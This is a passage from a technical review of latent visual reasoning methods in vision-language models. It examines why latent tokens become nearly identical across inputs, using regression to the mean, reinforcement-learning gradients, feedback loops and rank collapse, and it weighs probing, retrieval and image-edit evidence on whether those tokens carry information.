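Registers resemble sinks in some respects. Darcet and colleagues report that registers take over the role of the outlier patches, and Su and colleagues include background patches among the sinks of image models. If registers also hold information about the particular image, as the outlier patches do, they support the idea that special tokens can replace sinks, but not that sinks are alike across inputs.

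The sink explanation has not been tested for pause tokens. They seem like good candidates because they share one embedding and carry no text, but they usually follow the question, and the tokens that Fu and colleagues inserted there did not displace the first token as the sink. The explanation is also untested for the dummy tokens that Xiao and colleagues placed after LVR's inputs, because they did not report how much attention those tokens received.

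### Attending to a sink instead of being one

Sinks could also make latent tokens alike indirectly. Suppose most heads at a latent position match nothing in the image or the question, so they put their attention weight on the first token and add almost nothing to the latent token's state. The state then depends mainly on the vector that entered the position and on the feedforward blocks, and attention adds little information about the particular question. This would produce similar states even if no token attended to the latent tokens.

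The published evidence is mixed. In the attention map from *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, LVR's latent positions attend only weakly to the part of the image that contains the answer, but *Beyond Visual Memory* found that latent positions do attend to the image. A direct test would measure, in each head, the share of a latent position's attention that goes to the first token, and compare it with the share for ordinary words after the same question.

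This explanation fits dummy tokens better, since they start out identical and stay alike if their heads are idle. Latent tokens can already differ between questions when they enter the first layer. Idle heads would not remove that difference, so something else must keep it small from the start or reduce it as the loop continues.

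## What in training makes latent tokens converge?

In LVR, ILVR and LanteRn, the similarity most likely comes from the training phase that matches latent tokens to targets. A model that can't predict a target reduces its loss most by producing the average target, which is the same for every question. Reinforcement learning then does little to separate the tokens, because its reward usually applies only to the text, and the feedback loop may shrink any remaining differences. Monet and Coconut need another explanation, since Monet's targets were themselves nearly constant and Coconut has no targets for its latent tokens.

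### Why a model produces the average target

LVR and LanteRn train each latent token on its squared distance from the target. Suppose a model can't tell which of many targets v belongs to the current question, so it produces the same vector c every time. If v̄ is the average target, the expected loss is

E|c − v|² = |c − v̄|² + E|v − v̄|²

The second term doesn't depend on c, and the first is zero when c = v̄, so the average target is the best constant output. A model with partial information does best by averaging over the targets consistent with that information, which is regression to the mean.

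If a model can't tell apart two equally common questions with targets (1, 2) and (1, −2), its average squared error is lowest when it outputs the average of the targets, (1, 0), for both. The error is then 4 on each question, while always outputting (1, 2) gives 0 on one and 16 on the other, or 8 on average. The targets have a cosine similarity of −0.6, but the best outputs are identical, so their cosine similarity is 1. A cosine-based loss like Mirage's gives the same result here, because (1, 0) also has the highest average cosine similarity with the two targets, about 0.45.

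The formula from the discussion of anisotropy shows how little a model would have to predict to produce the published similarities. If the targets have a shared part m and specific parts with mean squared length s², and the model predicts a share r of the specific variance, the expected cosine between its outputs is

|m|² / (|m|² + r · s²)

LVR's targets had a mean cosine similarity of 0.22 across questions, and its latent tokens had one of 0.85, which implies an r of about 5%. The same calculation gives about 11% for ILVR and 3% for LanteRn. These shares hold only if regression to the mean explains all of the extra similarity.

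The cosine between each latent token and its own target is a rough check. A constant output equal to the average target would have a cosine of |m| / √(|m|² + s²) with a typical target. This is the square root of the cosine between targets, which is 0.22 for LVR, so the expected value is √0.22, or 0.47. When Viveiros and colleagues let LVR run freely, its latent tokens had an average cosine of 0.47 with their targets over seven positions.

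The match is partly a coincidence, because LVR's outputs do vary. If that variation were unrelated to the targets, the cosine would fall to about 0.43. If LVR were an ideal predictor of 5% of the variance, the cosine would be about 0.51. The measured value lies between these, so some of the variation seems to be related to the targets. A retrieval test supports this. It ranked the targets of all 300 questions by similarity to LVR's prediction for each question, and the correct target came first for 3.3% of questions, compared with 0.3% by chance. For ILVR and LanteRn, the correct target came first no more often than chance.

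LVR's results also differ between studies. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* reports a cosine similarity of only 0.29 between free-running tokens from its own training run of LVR and their targets on VisCoT. It doesn't report the similarity between targets, so the same check isn't possible.

Cosine similarity with the target is therefore a poor sign of learning unless one knows what a constant output would score. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) describes the uncentred cosine, averaged over positions, as the metric reported in work on LVR, and computes it under teacher forcing. LanteRn's targets have a mean cosine of 0.60 with one another, so a constant output would score about 0.77 on this metric.

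LVR fails to predict its targets even though they are features of patches in the image it has just processed, which it could in principle copy if it found the right region. The averaging therefore reflects the trained model's limits, and better training could reduce it. Even when the model had received the correct features for every preceding position, the cosine similarity between its next latent token and the target never exceeded 0.54.

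In *CoLVR*, Ding, Meng and colleagues (2026) also attribute the convergence to fixed targets, based on an analysis of Mirage. They used UMAP to project Mirage's latent tokens from different test samples onto two dimensions, and tokens from the same step formed tight clusters. The plot confirms that these tokens are similar but can't identify the cause, because it doesn't include a version of Mirage trained without targets.

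Regression to the mean can't explain why Monet's latent tokens converge. An ideal predictor's outputs vary at most as much as its targets, but Monet's latent tokens varied slightly more than their targets.

### A reward that reaches only the text

Once the targets are removed, most of these models go through reinforcement learning with GRPO. For each question, the model generates a group of answers (eight in the setup of Xiao and colleagues), and each answer gets a reward for being correct and in the right format. Training then raises the probability of the text in answers that scored above the group's average and lowers it for the rest.

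To calculate this update, the trainer runs each answer through the model again. In LVR's version, it reuses the latent vectors saved from the first run as fixed inputs. Ordinary training would calculate how changing a latent vector affects the answer's probability, then adjust the computation that produced the vector. Fixing the vectors prevents this adjustment. The latent tokens still shift somewhat because text and latent positions share the same weights, but training doesn't reward them for differing between images.

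The latent tokens of LanteRn and Monet were already this similar before reinforcement learning, so the missing gradient didn't cause the similarity, though it may help explain why reinforcement learning doesn't fix it. Restoring the gradient may not be enough, because Monet's reward does reach its latent tokens.

*VITAL* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether a gradient from the answer is enough. It trains a vision-language model to answer questions about scans and other medical images after one to four latent steps. The model runs the same loop in training as in normal use, without supplied targets as inputs, so the gradient from the answer loss can flow back through the latent states. Two more losses apply to every state. For one, a small language model has to write out a step of the reasoning from the state. For the other, a small network called a projector has to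 turn the state into the features that a separate medical image encoder computes for the relevant region. The small language model and the projector are removed after training.

They measured the similarity between the latent states of one input and averaged it over the test set.

| Training signal | Cosine, first and fourth state | Accuracy, in-domain tests | Accuracy, VQA-RAD | Accuracy, in-house brain scans |
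|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.974 | 45.5% | 58.3% | 56.6% |
| Answer and image region | 0.887 | 67.8% | 71.6% | 70.6% |
| Answer, image region and reasoning text | 0.776 | 81.1% | 74.3% | 80.5% |

With the answer loss alone, every pair of states had a cosine similarity above 0.97. Gradients from this loss could reach the states, so a complete lack of gradient can't be the cause. More plausibly, a correct answer constrains each state too little, because the same answer may be compatible with many sequences of states, including four copies of one vector.

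These similarities are within sequences, and the paper reports none across inputs. There is some evidence that the added losses made the states follow the image more closely. The researchers reattached the projector and found the image patch most similar to its output. That patch was inside the correct region in 65.4% of cases for VITAL, against 32.3% for the answer-only model. But a fixed vector that resembled lesions in general would also match different patches in different images, so better localisation doesn't prove that the states vary across inputs.

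The accuracy scores listed for the answer-only model may not come from a model with latent states, because Li and colleagues report the same three scores for a model they fine-tuned to answer directly. The two extra losses also use region annotations and written reasoning, so the higher accuracy may come from that information rather than from the greater variety of the states.

### Differences that shrink around the loop

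Feeding a state back into the model can also make sequences converge. The simplest case is a contracting map, a function that brings any two inputs closer together. An example is f(z) = 0.5z + 1, with single numbers in place of vectors. Applying it repeatedly to 10 gives 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and applying it to −6 gives −2, 0, 1 and 1.5. The difference between the two sequences halves at every step, from 16 to 1, and both approach 2. If latent tokens behaved like this, the vectors for two questions could start out different and end up nearly the same.

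But a latent position can also attend to the image and the question, which makes the function depend on the input. Suppose the function is 0.5z + 1 for one image and 0.5z + 3 for another. The sequences approach 2 and 6. Even if both start from 0, the difference between them grows from 0 to 2, 3 and 3.5, and approaches 4. Contraction erases only differences in the starting vector. For latent tokens to be alike across inputs, the input must also have little effect on each step.

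LVR's latent tokens respond weakly to changes in the image. Xiao and colleagues edited images by changing a colour, removing an object, swapping a shape or swapping the positions of objects. They tested 512 pairs for each type of edit and kept the question the same. The edit changed the correct answer in more than 80% of pairs. For every type of edit, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between LVR's averaged latent tokens before and after was below 0.0005. The distances in the model's final hidden state were 30 to 55 times as large. Averaging over latent tokens can hide changes at single positions, so it may account for part of that difference.

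Nobody has directly tested whether the loop contracts. Similarity across inputs rises from step to step in Mirage, LVR and Monet, as it would if the loop contracted, but it could also rise if later targets are harder to predict.

Two experiments come closer to showing what in training makes latent tokens converge. In one, Viveiros and colleagues gave LVR the correct targets for its first few latent positions and reported the cosine similarity between each predicted token and its target.

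| Targets supplied | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.484 | 0.495 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.469 | 0.449 | 0.430 |
| First only | 0.484 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.514 | 0.494 | 0.471 | 0.451 |
| All earlier positions | 0.484 | 0.507 | 0.522 | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.493 | 0.478 |

The researchers interpret these figures as error accumulation, and free-running does worsen the results. The gap between the first and last rows reaches 0.05 at the fourth position but then stops growing. Both rows fall by about 0.06 from the fourth position to the seventh, so the late decline occurs even when the model receives the correct vector at every earlier step, perhaps because later patches are harder to predict.

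The middle row is also some evidence against strong contraction. A single correct vector at the first position still improves the prediction by 0.02 six steps later, and the benefit hardly fades after the third position. In the halving example, less than a thirtieth of an initial difference would remain after five steps. But later latent positions can attend directly to the first one, so the benefit may not have passed through the loop.

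Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test with 16 latent positions. Their results look much stronger, but most of the increase in cosine with the targets comes from counting the supplied positions as perfect matches. On BLINK, the cosine rose from 0.21 with no targets supplied to 0.42 with four and 0.61 with eight. With all 16 supplied, it was exactly 1.00, which they explain is true by construction.

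If the figure is a plain average over 16 positions, one can work out the cosine for the positions that the model predicted itself:

- with four targets supplied, (16 × 0.4221 − 4) / 12 = 0.23, and
- with eight targets supplied, (16 × 0.6145 − 8) / 8 = 0.23.

The increase at the remaining positions is then only from 0.21 to 0.23, and on VisCoT from 0.29 to about 0.32. The paper doesn't define the average, but the close agreement between the two results on BLINK supports this reading. The 0.21 covers all 16 positions, while the 0.23 covers only the later ones, so the true benefit is somewhat larger if later positions are harder, as in the table above.

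Both experiments suggest that fed-back errors explain only a small part of the distance between latent tokens and their targets. They don't show how much the loop contributes to similarity across inputs, because neither team compared different questions while supplying targets. One could test this by swapping the first latent vectors of two questions and measuring how quickly the later ones return to their original values.

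VITAL helps separate the effects of the feedback loop from those of training. Its answer-only and full versions have the same architecture and loop, but the cosine between the first and fourth states was 0.974 in the answer-only version and 0.776 in the full one. Feedback therefore doesn't necessarily make the states of one input nearly identical. The states in the answer-only version also converged without teacher forcing, so convergence doesn't require a mismatch between training and normal use.

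### Loss of rank with depth

*Attention Is Not All You Need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proves that in a network of only attention layers, without residual connections or feedforward networks, all the tokens of a sequence approach the same vector as depth increases. The matrix of their hidden states therefore approaches rank 1.

Latent tokens converge because attention averages their values. Suppose two tokens have the values 0 and 1, and each gives 70% of its attention to itself and 30% to the other. After one layer the values are 0.3 and 0.7, and after two they are 0.42 and 0.58, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.4 and then to 0.16. In the full proof, the difference shrinks even faster because more similar tokens also produce more even attention weights.

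Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas also found that residual connections and feedforward networks counteract the loss of rank, and every model discussed here has both. Latent tokens might still seem especially exposed, since each latent step adds another full stack of layers. VITAL's language model has 36 layers, so by the fourth latent step a vector has a chain of 144 layers behind it. But ordinary tokens pass through the same layers and stay much more distinct.

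Another problem with rank collapse is that it makes the tokens of one sequence alike, while most of the evidence compares tokens across inputs. Two sequences can each collapse to a different vector, so rank collapse could contribute to the within-sequence similarity in Mirage or LVR, but it gives no general reason for the same latent token to be alike on two images. A few directions contain most of the variance of LVR's latent tokens, but this is a different kind of low rank because Xiao and colleagues calculated it over tokens from many questions.

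### Training that makes latent tokens vary

If regression to the mean is an important cause, a loss that penalises predicting the average target should help. Xiao and colleagues designed such a loss for their method, ReaLVR, which keeps LVR's architecture and changes only the reinforcement-learning phase.

1. The current model generates a new sequence of latent tokens from its own outputs. The trainer keeps the gradients through the whole loop, which restores the missing path.
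2. The average of the image features in the relevant region becomes the positive target, p⁺. The same averages from 16 other examples in the batch become negative targets.
3. For each latent token z, the trainer computes a margin, g = cos(z, p⁺) − max cos(z, p⁻), where the maximum is over the negatives. The loss is 0.5 − g, or zero if the margin is already above 0.5.
4. Positions that the correct answer attends to more than the model's own wrong answers do get a higher weight in this loss.

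A constant output does badly on this loss. Because it is the same for every example, it can't be closer on average to an example's own target than to the other targets, so its average margin can't be above zero. In the earlier example, the vector (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.45 with both targets, so its margin is 0. Producing the right target, (1, 2), gives a margin of 1.6.

The latent tokens did become more sensitive to the image. On the edited images, the cosine distance between ReaLVR's averaged latent tokens was 0.13 to 0.34, compared with less than 0.0005 for LVR. The question stayed the same, so the image alone produced the difference. This is the clearest published evidence that a change in training can make latent tokens depend on the input. The paper doesn't give ReaLVR's similarity between unrelated questions, so ReaLVR can't be compared directly with the other models, whose values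 were 0.82 to 0.98.

Accuracy rose as well, but by much less. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ReaLVR averaged 63.7% over five benchmarks, compared with 60.4% for LVR after ordinary reinforcement learning and 62.9% for ILVR. ReaLVR outscored LVR by 0.6 points on Qwen3-VL-8B, 1.1 points on Qwen3-VL-30B, and about 3 points on models from two other families.

Removing negative targets from ReaLVR lowered its average accuracy to 62.1%. Applying the loss to saved latent tokens instead of newly generated ones lowered it to 61.9%, the largest drop of any variant. The second result fits the missing-gradient argument, although both variants still did better than LVR.

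A more tightly controlled comparison kept the total weight of the visual loss the same and spread it evenly over positions. Adding negative targets raised average accuracy from 61.5% to 62.5% and the share of edited pairs with correct answers on both images from 22.4% to 42.5%. Contrast with other images thus seems to train the model to detect the edits, which matter little on ordinary benchmarks. But a model trained on the same data without latent tokens answered about 52% of those pairs correctly, more than either version, so varied latent tokens aren't the only way to achieve this.

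CoLVR first aligns all latent tokens with the average features of the whole image, then trains them with a contrastive loss. The positive target is the features of the same image with a hint drawn on it. To create negatives, CoLVR calculates the direction from the plain image's features to the hinted image's, rotates it by a random angle, and adds the result to the positive target. The loss is lower when latent tokens are closer to the positive target than to the negatives. During reinforcement learning, a further reward favours latent sequences that resemble one from a correct answer more than those from wrong answers.

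These negatives come from the same image, so the loss, unlike ReaLVR's, doesn't directly penalise a latent token for being the same on two different images. Ding and colleagues nonetheless report that CoLVR's tokens are more spread out than Mirage's in their UMAP plot, where Mirage's tokens lie 0.5 to 0.7 from their cluster centres on average. UMAP distorts distances and has no fixed scale, so these distances are weak evidence about the cosine similarity between the original vectors.

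CoLVR scored 65.8% on spatial-planning puzzles and 78.0% on jigsaws, compared with 60.0% and 70.0% for Mirage. On Tetris-like puzzles it gained only 1.3 points. A model with ordinary fine-tuning and no latent tokens scored 59.2% and 67.3% on the first two tasks, so CoLVR's latent tokens helped more than Mirage's uniform ones, which added little.

Accuracy thus rose along with variety in VITAL, ReaLVR and CoLVR, and the text-only methods SIM-CoT and PMPS likewise add training signals for the latent tokens. But each of these comparisons changes more than variety. An extra loss on latent tokens also updates weights that the model uses everywhere else, and it may improve how the model processes the image before any latent token appears. *Cosine Misleads* gives this alternative explanation in its subtitle: auxiliary losses reshape vision-language models, "not their latents".

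## Can nearly identical states still carry information about the input?

Nearly identical hidden states can still carry information about the input. For example, a simple classifier can identify a question's task type from LVR's latent tokens almost without error. There is much less evidence that these tokens encode the image detail that determines the answer.

### Naming the task from states with a cosine of 0.99

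On BLINK, whose tasks include counting objects, comparing depths and solving jigsaws, LVR's averaged latent tokens had a mean cosine of 0.9960 between questions of the same task and 0.9907 between questions of different tasks. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* also trained a linear probe (a linear classifier applied to hidden states) to identify the task from the averaged vector. In five-fold cross-validation on the 697 questions, the probe was right 99.9% of the time.

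Cosines this close to 1 hide how much the two figures differ. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is

|a − b|² = 2(1 − cos(a, b))

This gives 0.0080 for questions from the same task and 0.0186, or 2.3 times as much, for questions from different tasks. The distances themselves are 0.089 and 0.136, a ratio of about 1.5.

One can also estimate how far apart the tasks are. If the questions of every task scatter equally widely around that task's average, then

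squared distance between tasks = squared distance within a task + squared distance between the two task averages

The averages of two tasks are therefore about √0.0106, or 0.10, apart, while the state for a typical question is about √0.0040, or 0.06, from its own task's average. The scatter along the line joining two averages is smaller than 0.06, because it is spread over several directions. The tasks occupy distinguishable parts of one very small region, and a probe only has to learn the boundaries between them.

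### How a later layer can use a small difference

A linear probe computes w · h + b for each possible label, where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. A unit in a feedforward network starts with the same calculation. If two states share a part m, so that h₁ = m + d₁ and h₂ = m + d₂, their scores differ by w · (d₁ − d₂), because m cancels however large it is.

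The states (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5), for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.995. A unit with the weights (0, 20) turns them into 10 and −10. If the network then sets negative values to zero, the next layer receives 10 for the first state and 0 for the second.

A layer can distinguish nearly identical states without extreme weights. Before each layer, normalisation scales a state with 3,584 coordinates to a length of about 60. At that length, two states with a cosine of 0.9907 are about 8 apart. A weight vector of length 0.5 that points along the difference gives them scores about 4 apart, and in a softmax a difference of 4 changes the odds by a factor of about 55.

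Amplification enlarges everything that varies along w, so it helps only if the relevant difference is large compared with the other differences along w. The model also learns such weights only if training favors them. A successful probe therefore shows that a later layer could use the information, but only interventions can show whether it does.

### What to compare a probe with

The wording of a question is probably enough to identify the task without the image, since a jigsaw question is worded differently from a counting question. Xiao and colleagues applied the same tests to other states of the model, which helps show what the latent tokens contribute.

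| State | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Match between clusters and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| h_pre | 99.94% | 99.60% | 0.95 |
| Average latent token | 99.91% | 98.22% | 0.39 |
| Last latent token | 99.66% | 96.84% | 0.13 |
| Final hidden state | 99.54% | 96.41% | 0.27 |

The paper doesn't define h_pre, but the name suggests the state just before the latent tokens. If so, a probe could identify the task before the loop began, and the latent tokens only preserved that information.

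For the last column, the researchers clustered the states without using the labels and compared the clusters with the tasks. They measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. The index falls from 0.95 to 0.39 and then to 0.13, while the linear probe hardly gets worse. The task is therefore no longer the most obvious difference between the states, although it can still be read along some direction. Clustering depends on whatever varies most, so it can miss a weaker difference that a trained probe detects.

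Another problem is that the vectors have so many dimensions that a linear classifier can usually fit any labels to them, even random ones. There are 697 vectors with 3,584 coordinates each. In the same way, a line can divide three points in a plane into any two groups, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. Accuracy on the training questions therefore wouldn't show whether the states carry information about the input, and the 99.9% is informative only because it comes from questions outside the training set. The neural network is a more powerful probe, but it did worse than the linear probe on every state, probably because it overfitted so few examples.

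A few further controls would make the result easier to interpret. The same probe should fall to chance accuracy when the labels are shuffled. If the questions were reworded so that every task used similar language, the probe would have to rely on more than the template. The probe could also be trained on dummy tokens placed after the same questions. Dummy tokens can also attend to the question, so if the probe identified the task equally well from them, the result would not show anything specific to latent reasoning. Xiao and colleagues measured the similarity of such dummy tokens but do not report probing them.

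The most useful probe would keep the task fixed and test for something that only the image determines, such as which of two marked points is closer to the camera. This is because a state can perfectly encode that the question is about depth without containing any information about the depth in the image.

### How few directions the states use

The states also vary along remarkably few directions. On BLINK, where four directions contain 90% of the variance of LVR's latent tokens, 24 contain 99%. Xiao and colleagues also report the participation ratio,

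PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. It equals k if the variance is spread evenly over k directions. The image embeddings on BLINK have a ratio of 54, the latent tokens 2.6, and the last latent token alone 1.35. A ratio of 1.35 implies that a single direction holds between 74% and 86% of the variance, since the largest share has to lie between 1/PR and √(1/PR).

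A few directions are enough to tell many tasks apart. Four coordinates, each either high or low, can distinguish 16 groups. BLINK has a limited number of task types, so if the task determines most of the variation in the latent tokens, it is unsurprising to find only four directions of variation.

On VisCoT, 51 directions explain 90% of the variance and 909 explain 99%. The states can therefore spread out more than they do on BLINK, although the VisCoT sample was also seven times as large, which makes weak directions easier to detect.

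The low figures don't rule out more detailed information about the input. On VisCoT, going from 90% to 99% of the variance takes more than 850 additional directions, which could record the shape or colour of one object. Variance measures the size of a difference, and a small difference can be perfectly consistent and therefore readable, as with the task label.

### Edits that change the right answer

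The image edits that showed how weakly LVR's latent tokens respond to the picture also test whether those tokens carry a detail that decides the answer. The edits changed a mug's colour or removed a ball, for example, while the question stayed the same. The last column gives the cosine distance between the averaged latent tokens before and after the edit.

| Edit (512 pairs each) | Right answer changed | LVR's answer changed | Movement of LVR's latent tokens |
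|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changed | 86% | 6% | 0.00016 |
| Object removed | 81% | 13% | 0.00045 |
| Shape swapped | 85% | 13% | 0.00025 |
| Positions swapped | 85% | 11% | 0.00016 |

ReaLVR's tokens moved by 0.13 to 0.34.

On the same scale, two BLINK questions of the same task are 0.0040 apart, 9 to 25 times as far as LVR's tokens moved. Harmless changes to brightness, contrast, rotation and cropping left the averaged tokens of the altered images 0.0008 apart, more than any of the four decisive edits did. Blur and jitter, also harmless, left them only 0.00005 to 0.00012 apart, less than any of the edits did. The size of the movement therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether the right answer has changed, though these comparisons are rough because the two tests may have used different images.

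LVR's tokens therefore identify the task but barely change with the detail that determines the answer. They may still encode that detail. Repeated runs on an unaltered image differed by only 0.00000003, so even the smallest change in the table is a response to the edit. If a colour change always moved the tokens in the same direction, a probe might learn to tell a red mug from a blue one. This would be harder than identifying the task, because the differences between ordinary questions are many times larger than the effect of an edit. No one seems to have published such a probe.

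Averaging could also hide a larger change at one position. If only one of eight similar latent tokens changed with the input, the average would move an eighth as far as that token. Cosine distance grows with the square of the movement, so the average's distance would be 1/64 of the token's. The token's own distance would then be between about 0.010 and 0.029, still well below ReaLVR's averaged distance. Xiao and colleagues also compared how much each position varied across inputs. LVR scored 0.01 and ReaLVR 0.07 on their measure of how far the most variable token stands out, so there is little sign that LVR's response is concentrated in one token.

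The answers are harder to interpret than the distances because the model may have been repeating an earlier answer. The numbers of changed answers match those from an experiment in which the model answered a question about the original image, then answered the same question about the edited image in the same conversation, with its first answer still in view. Among the pairs whose right answer changed, LVR was correct on 77% to 79% of the originals and on only 8% to 11% of the edited images.

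The conversation format doesn't force a model to repeat its answer. ReaLVR changed its answer in 77% to 81% of these pairs, where the edit changed the right answer, and a model trained on the same examples without latent tokens did so in 59% to 64%. When the edit left the right answer unchanged, ReaLVR changed its answer in 5% to 7% of pairs, compared with 11% to 13% for the other model, so ReaLVR wasn't simply more prone to changing its answer.

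But LVR may be unusually prone to repeating itself. On MMVP, a benchmark of subtle visual differences that gives each image its own conversation, LVR scored 64.2% and ReaLVR 72.0%. That 8-point gap is much smaller than the gap of about 70 points on the edited images, so LVR as a whole seems to detect more visual detail than the conversations suggest. The paper doesn't specify whether the latent tokens came from the same conversations. If they did, the tokens for the edited image could also attend to the earlier latent tokens, which might have kept the two sets alike.

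### Matching the tokens to their own image

The retrieval experiment by Viveiros and colleagues tests whether the latent tokens contain any content specific to their image. If the tokens captured what distinguishes their image from the others, the matching oracle latents should rank near the top of all 300. LVR did slightly better than chance.

| Model | Match ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
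|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 0.3% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| LVR | 3.3% | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| LanteRn, before reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| LanteRn, after reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Monet, before reinforcement learning | 1.0% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Monet, after reinforcement learning | 2.0% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Chance | 0.3% | 1.6% | 3.3% |

A model that produced the same vector every time would score at chance. Its ranking would be identical for all 300 questions, so the correct match would rank first for exactly one question and in the top ten for exactly ten. All the models did better than that in the last column, with roughly 17 to 30 correct matches in the top ten. Their tokens seem to contain some information about the individual image, but very little in a form that resembles the targets. On the Tetris-like puzzles, the retrained LanteRn was no better than chance,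 with 2.2% in the top ten against an expected 2.4%.

Using raw cosines makes this test harsh for states with a large shared part. Suppose two images have the targets (1, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 1), and the model produces (3, 0.3, 0) for the first image and (3, 0, 0.3) for the second. Each prediction correctly has its small extra value in the same coordinate as its target, but both are closer to the first target. The second prediction has a cosine of 0.70 with the first target and 0.60 with its own, because the shared 3 raises the cosine more for the target with the larger first coordinate. Retrieval is then right for one image in two, which is chance. It would be right for both if the predictions were centred first. The low scores therefore show that the raw vectors are poor copies of their targets, but do not rule out content that a trained probe could recover.

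Li and colleagues tested Monet more directly. They saved the latent tokens that Monet generated for images and questions from V\*. Then they wrote 30 new multiple-choice questions about other attributes of the objects in the same regions, and gave Monet the saved tokens without the image. Monet did worse than models that guessed from the question text alone. With the original image, Monet and the larger model Qwen3-VL-32B each answered 23 of the 30 questions correctly (76.67%), so the questions were answerable.

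The result counts against the idea that Monet's tokens work as a picture of the region, but it is less clear whether they carry no information at all. A model that found nothing useful in the tokens could still have guessed from the text, so a score below the guessing baseline suggests that the unusual input also disturbed it. The test also requires information that the original task did not. If the first question was about the colour of a scarf, tokens that recorded only the colour would have been enough to answer it, but not a new question about the material. With 30 four-option questions, for instance, a guesser's score would also vary by about 8 percentage points from chance alone.

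### Intermediate results in text-only models

In text-only models, researchers can choose tasks whose intermediate results they know exactly. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small three-layer transformer with the CODI method on chains of modular arithmetic. The model receives numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and has to compute

s₁ = x₁, then sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

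The inputs 3, 7 and 4 give s₂ = 3 · 7 + 1 = 22 and then s₃ = 22 · 4 + 1 = 89, which is 39 modulo 50. The latent tokens should hold the intermediate result, 22.

When Liang and Pan multiplied the states at the six latent positions by the output matrix, the correct s₂ had an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71, depending on the position, compared with 0.02 for a random guess among 50 values. Linear probes identified s₂ with near certainty. The latent tokens' states must therefore vary between inputs at least enough to distinguish the possible values of s₂.

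All six tokens carried the same number, so tokens within a sequence can repeat a value and still carry information about the input. Earlier, a CODI model solving a word problem about a brooch also repeated the value 130 at every second latent token. But Liang and Pan don't report the cosine similarity of their states across inputs, so it is unknown whether those states were nearly identical.

Only some of the input could be read from the latent tokens. The last input, x₃, could not be read at their positions, but it could be read at the answer position with a probability of about 0.85, and the model combined it with s₂ there. Saying that a state "carries information about the input" is therefore incomplete without specifying which information.

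Liang and Pan could read both intermediate results in three-step chains, but from four steps on they could reliably read only the last one or two. They attribute this to the arithmetic. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 turns the 50 possible values into five (0, 10, 20, 30 and 40), so most of what came before no longer affects the answer. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information like this. A model can therefore do well by tracking only the end of the chain.

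With a prime modulus such as 41, no multiplier merges values, so the answer depends on the whole chain. Accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result disappeared from the latent tokens. Liang and Pan found the same pattern when they replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary lookup tables, some that merged values and some that kept them all distinct. So latent tokens can lack an intermediate result because the task doesn't require it, or because the model hasn't learned to compute it.

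A result that a probe can read may originate before the latent tokens. In the two-step task, the probe found s₂ at the marker that opens the latent block, before the first latent token. Similarly, BLINK's task label seems to have been readable before LVR's loop.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found a similar pattern in a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut to solve puzzles about chains of invented categories. For example, given "every dax is a wug" and "every wug is a blicket", the model had to decide whether Rex the dax is a blicket. The researchers converted the state at each reasoning step into word scores, kept only the names in the puzzle and rescaled their probabilities. In Coconut, the final answer dominated from the start, whereas in a comparison model that wrote its steps out, the next category in the chain dominated at first and the answer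 took over at the end.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the model computes the answer directly from the question and copies it through the latent tokens. A probe could correctly find the answer in those tokens, but this would be misleading as evidence of step-by-step reasoning. The readout can find more than final answers, though. In a small model that the team trained from scratch on simplified puzzles, it showed the correct next step alongside other possible ones.

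### States that don't read as words

Converting a state into word scores can also fail completely. Xiao and colleagues tried it on a version of ReaLVR built on Google's Gemma-3-12B. They multiplied the states of eight latent tokens from each of 47 questions by the output matrix and left special tokens out of the ranking. For all 376 states, the top result was the character "<", with a probability of 1.0. The output matrix was working, since it gave the right continuations when the model wrote the answer "27B" to a question about an image.

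Training probably explains this. A written marker that begins with "<" follows every block of latent tokens, so the model learned to predict that character. The latent states had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the output matrix's row for "<", compared with 0.02 for a randomly chosen row.

States can have the same top word on every input and still carry a lot of other information. The score of a word v is uᵥ · h, where h is the state and uᵥ is the word's row in the output matrix. If all states share a part m that points towards the row for "<", m adds a large amount to that character's score on every input, so it always ranks first. The input-specific part d still changes the scores of the other words, but softmax makes their probabilities too small to notice. A cosine of 0.41 also means that the direction of "<" accounts for only 0.41², or about 17%, of a state's squared length.

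The complete list of scores preserves almost all the information in the state. A vocabulary has many more words than a state has coordinates, so the scores generally determine the state, apart from the rescaling that precedes the output matrix. Information is lost when only the highest-scoring word is considered. Brauer and colleagues avoided this loss for filler dots by subtracting the average scores across examples, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did so by comparing only the scores of the names in the puzzle. Either method could be applied to the 376 states.

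Xiao and colleagues instead cite the 99.9% task probe as evidence that the states contain information. But the table with that result labels the probed vectors as LVR's. If the label is right, the probe was run on a differently trained model, and the content of the states that read as "<" remains untested.

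## Does the model's answer depend on these states?

In the vision-language models tested, the answer depends very little on what the latent tokens contain. Replacing the tokens with noise, zeros or one shared vector usually changes accuracy by only a few points. A model can learn to depend on its latent tokens if they hold information that the image lacks, but it is then poor at producing useful tokens itself.

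### Why the two links need separate tests

The input can affect the answer through the latent tokens, as in the causal chain of Li and colleagues, or directly, because the answer tokens can attend to the image and the question. A toy model with single numbers in place of vectors shows how the routes combine. Let x be the input, z the latent token and y the score of the correct answer:

z = m + a · x

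y = b · z + c · x

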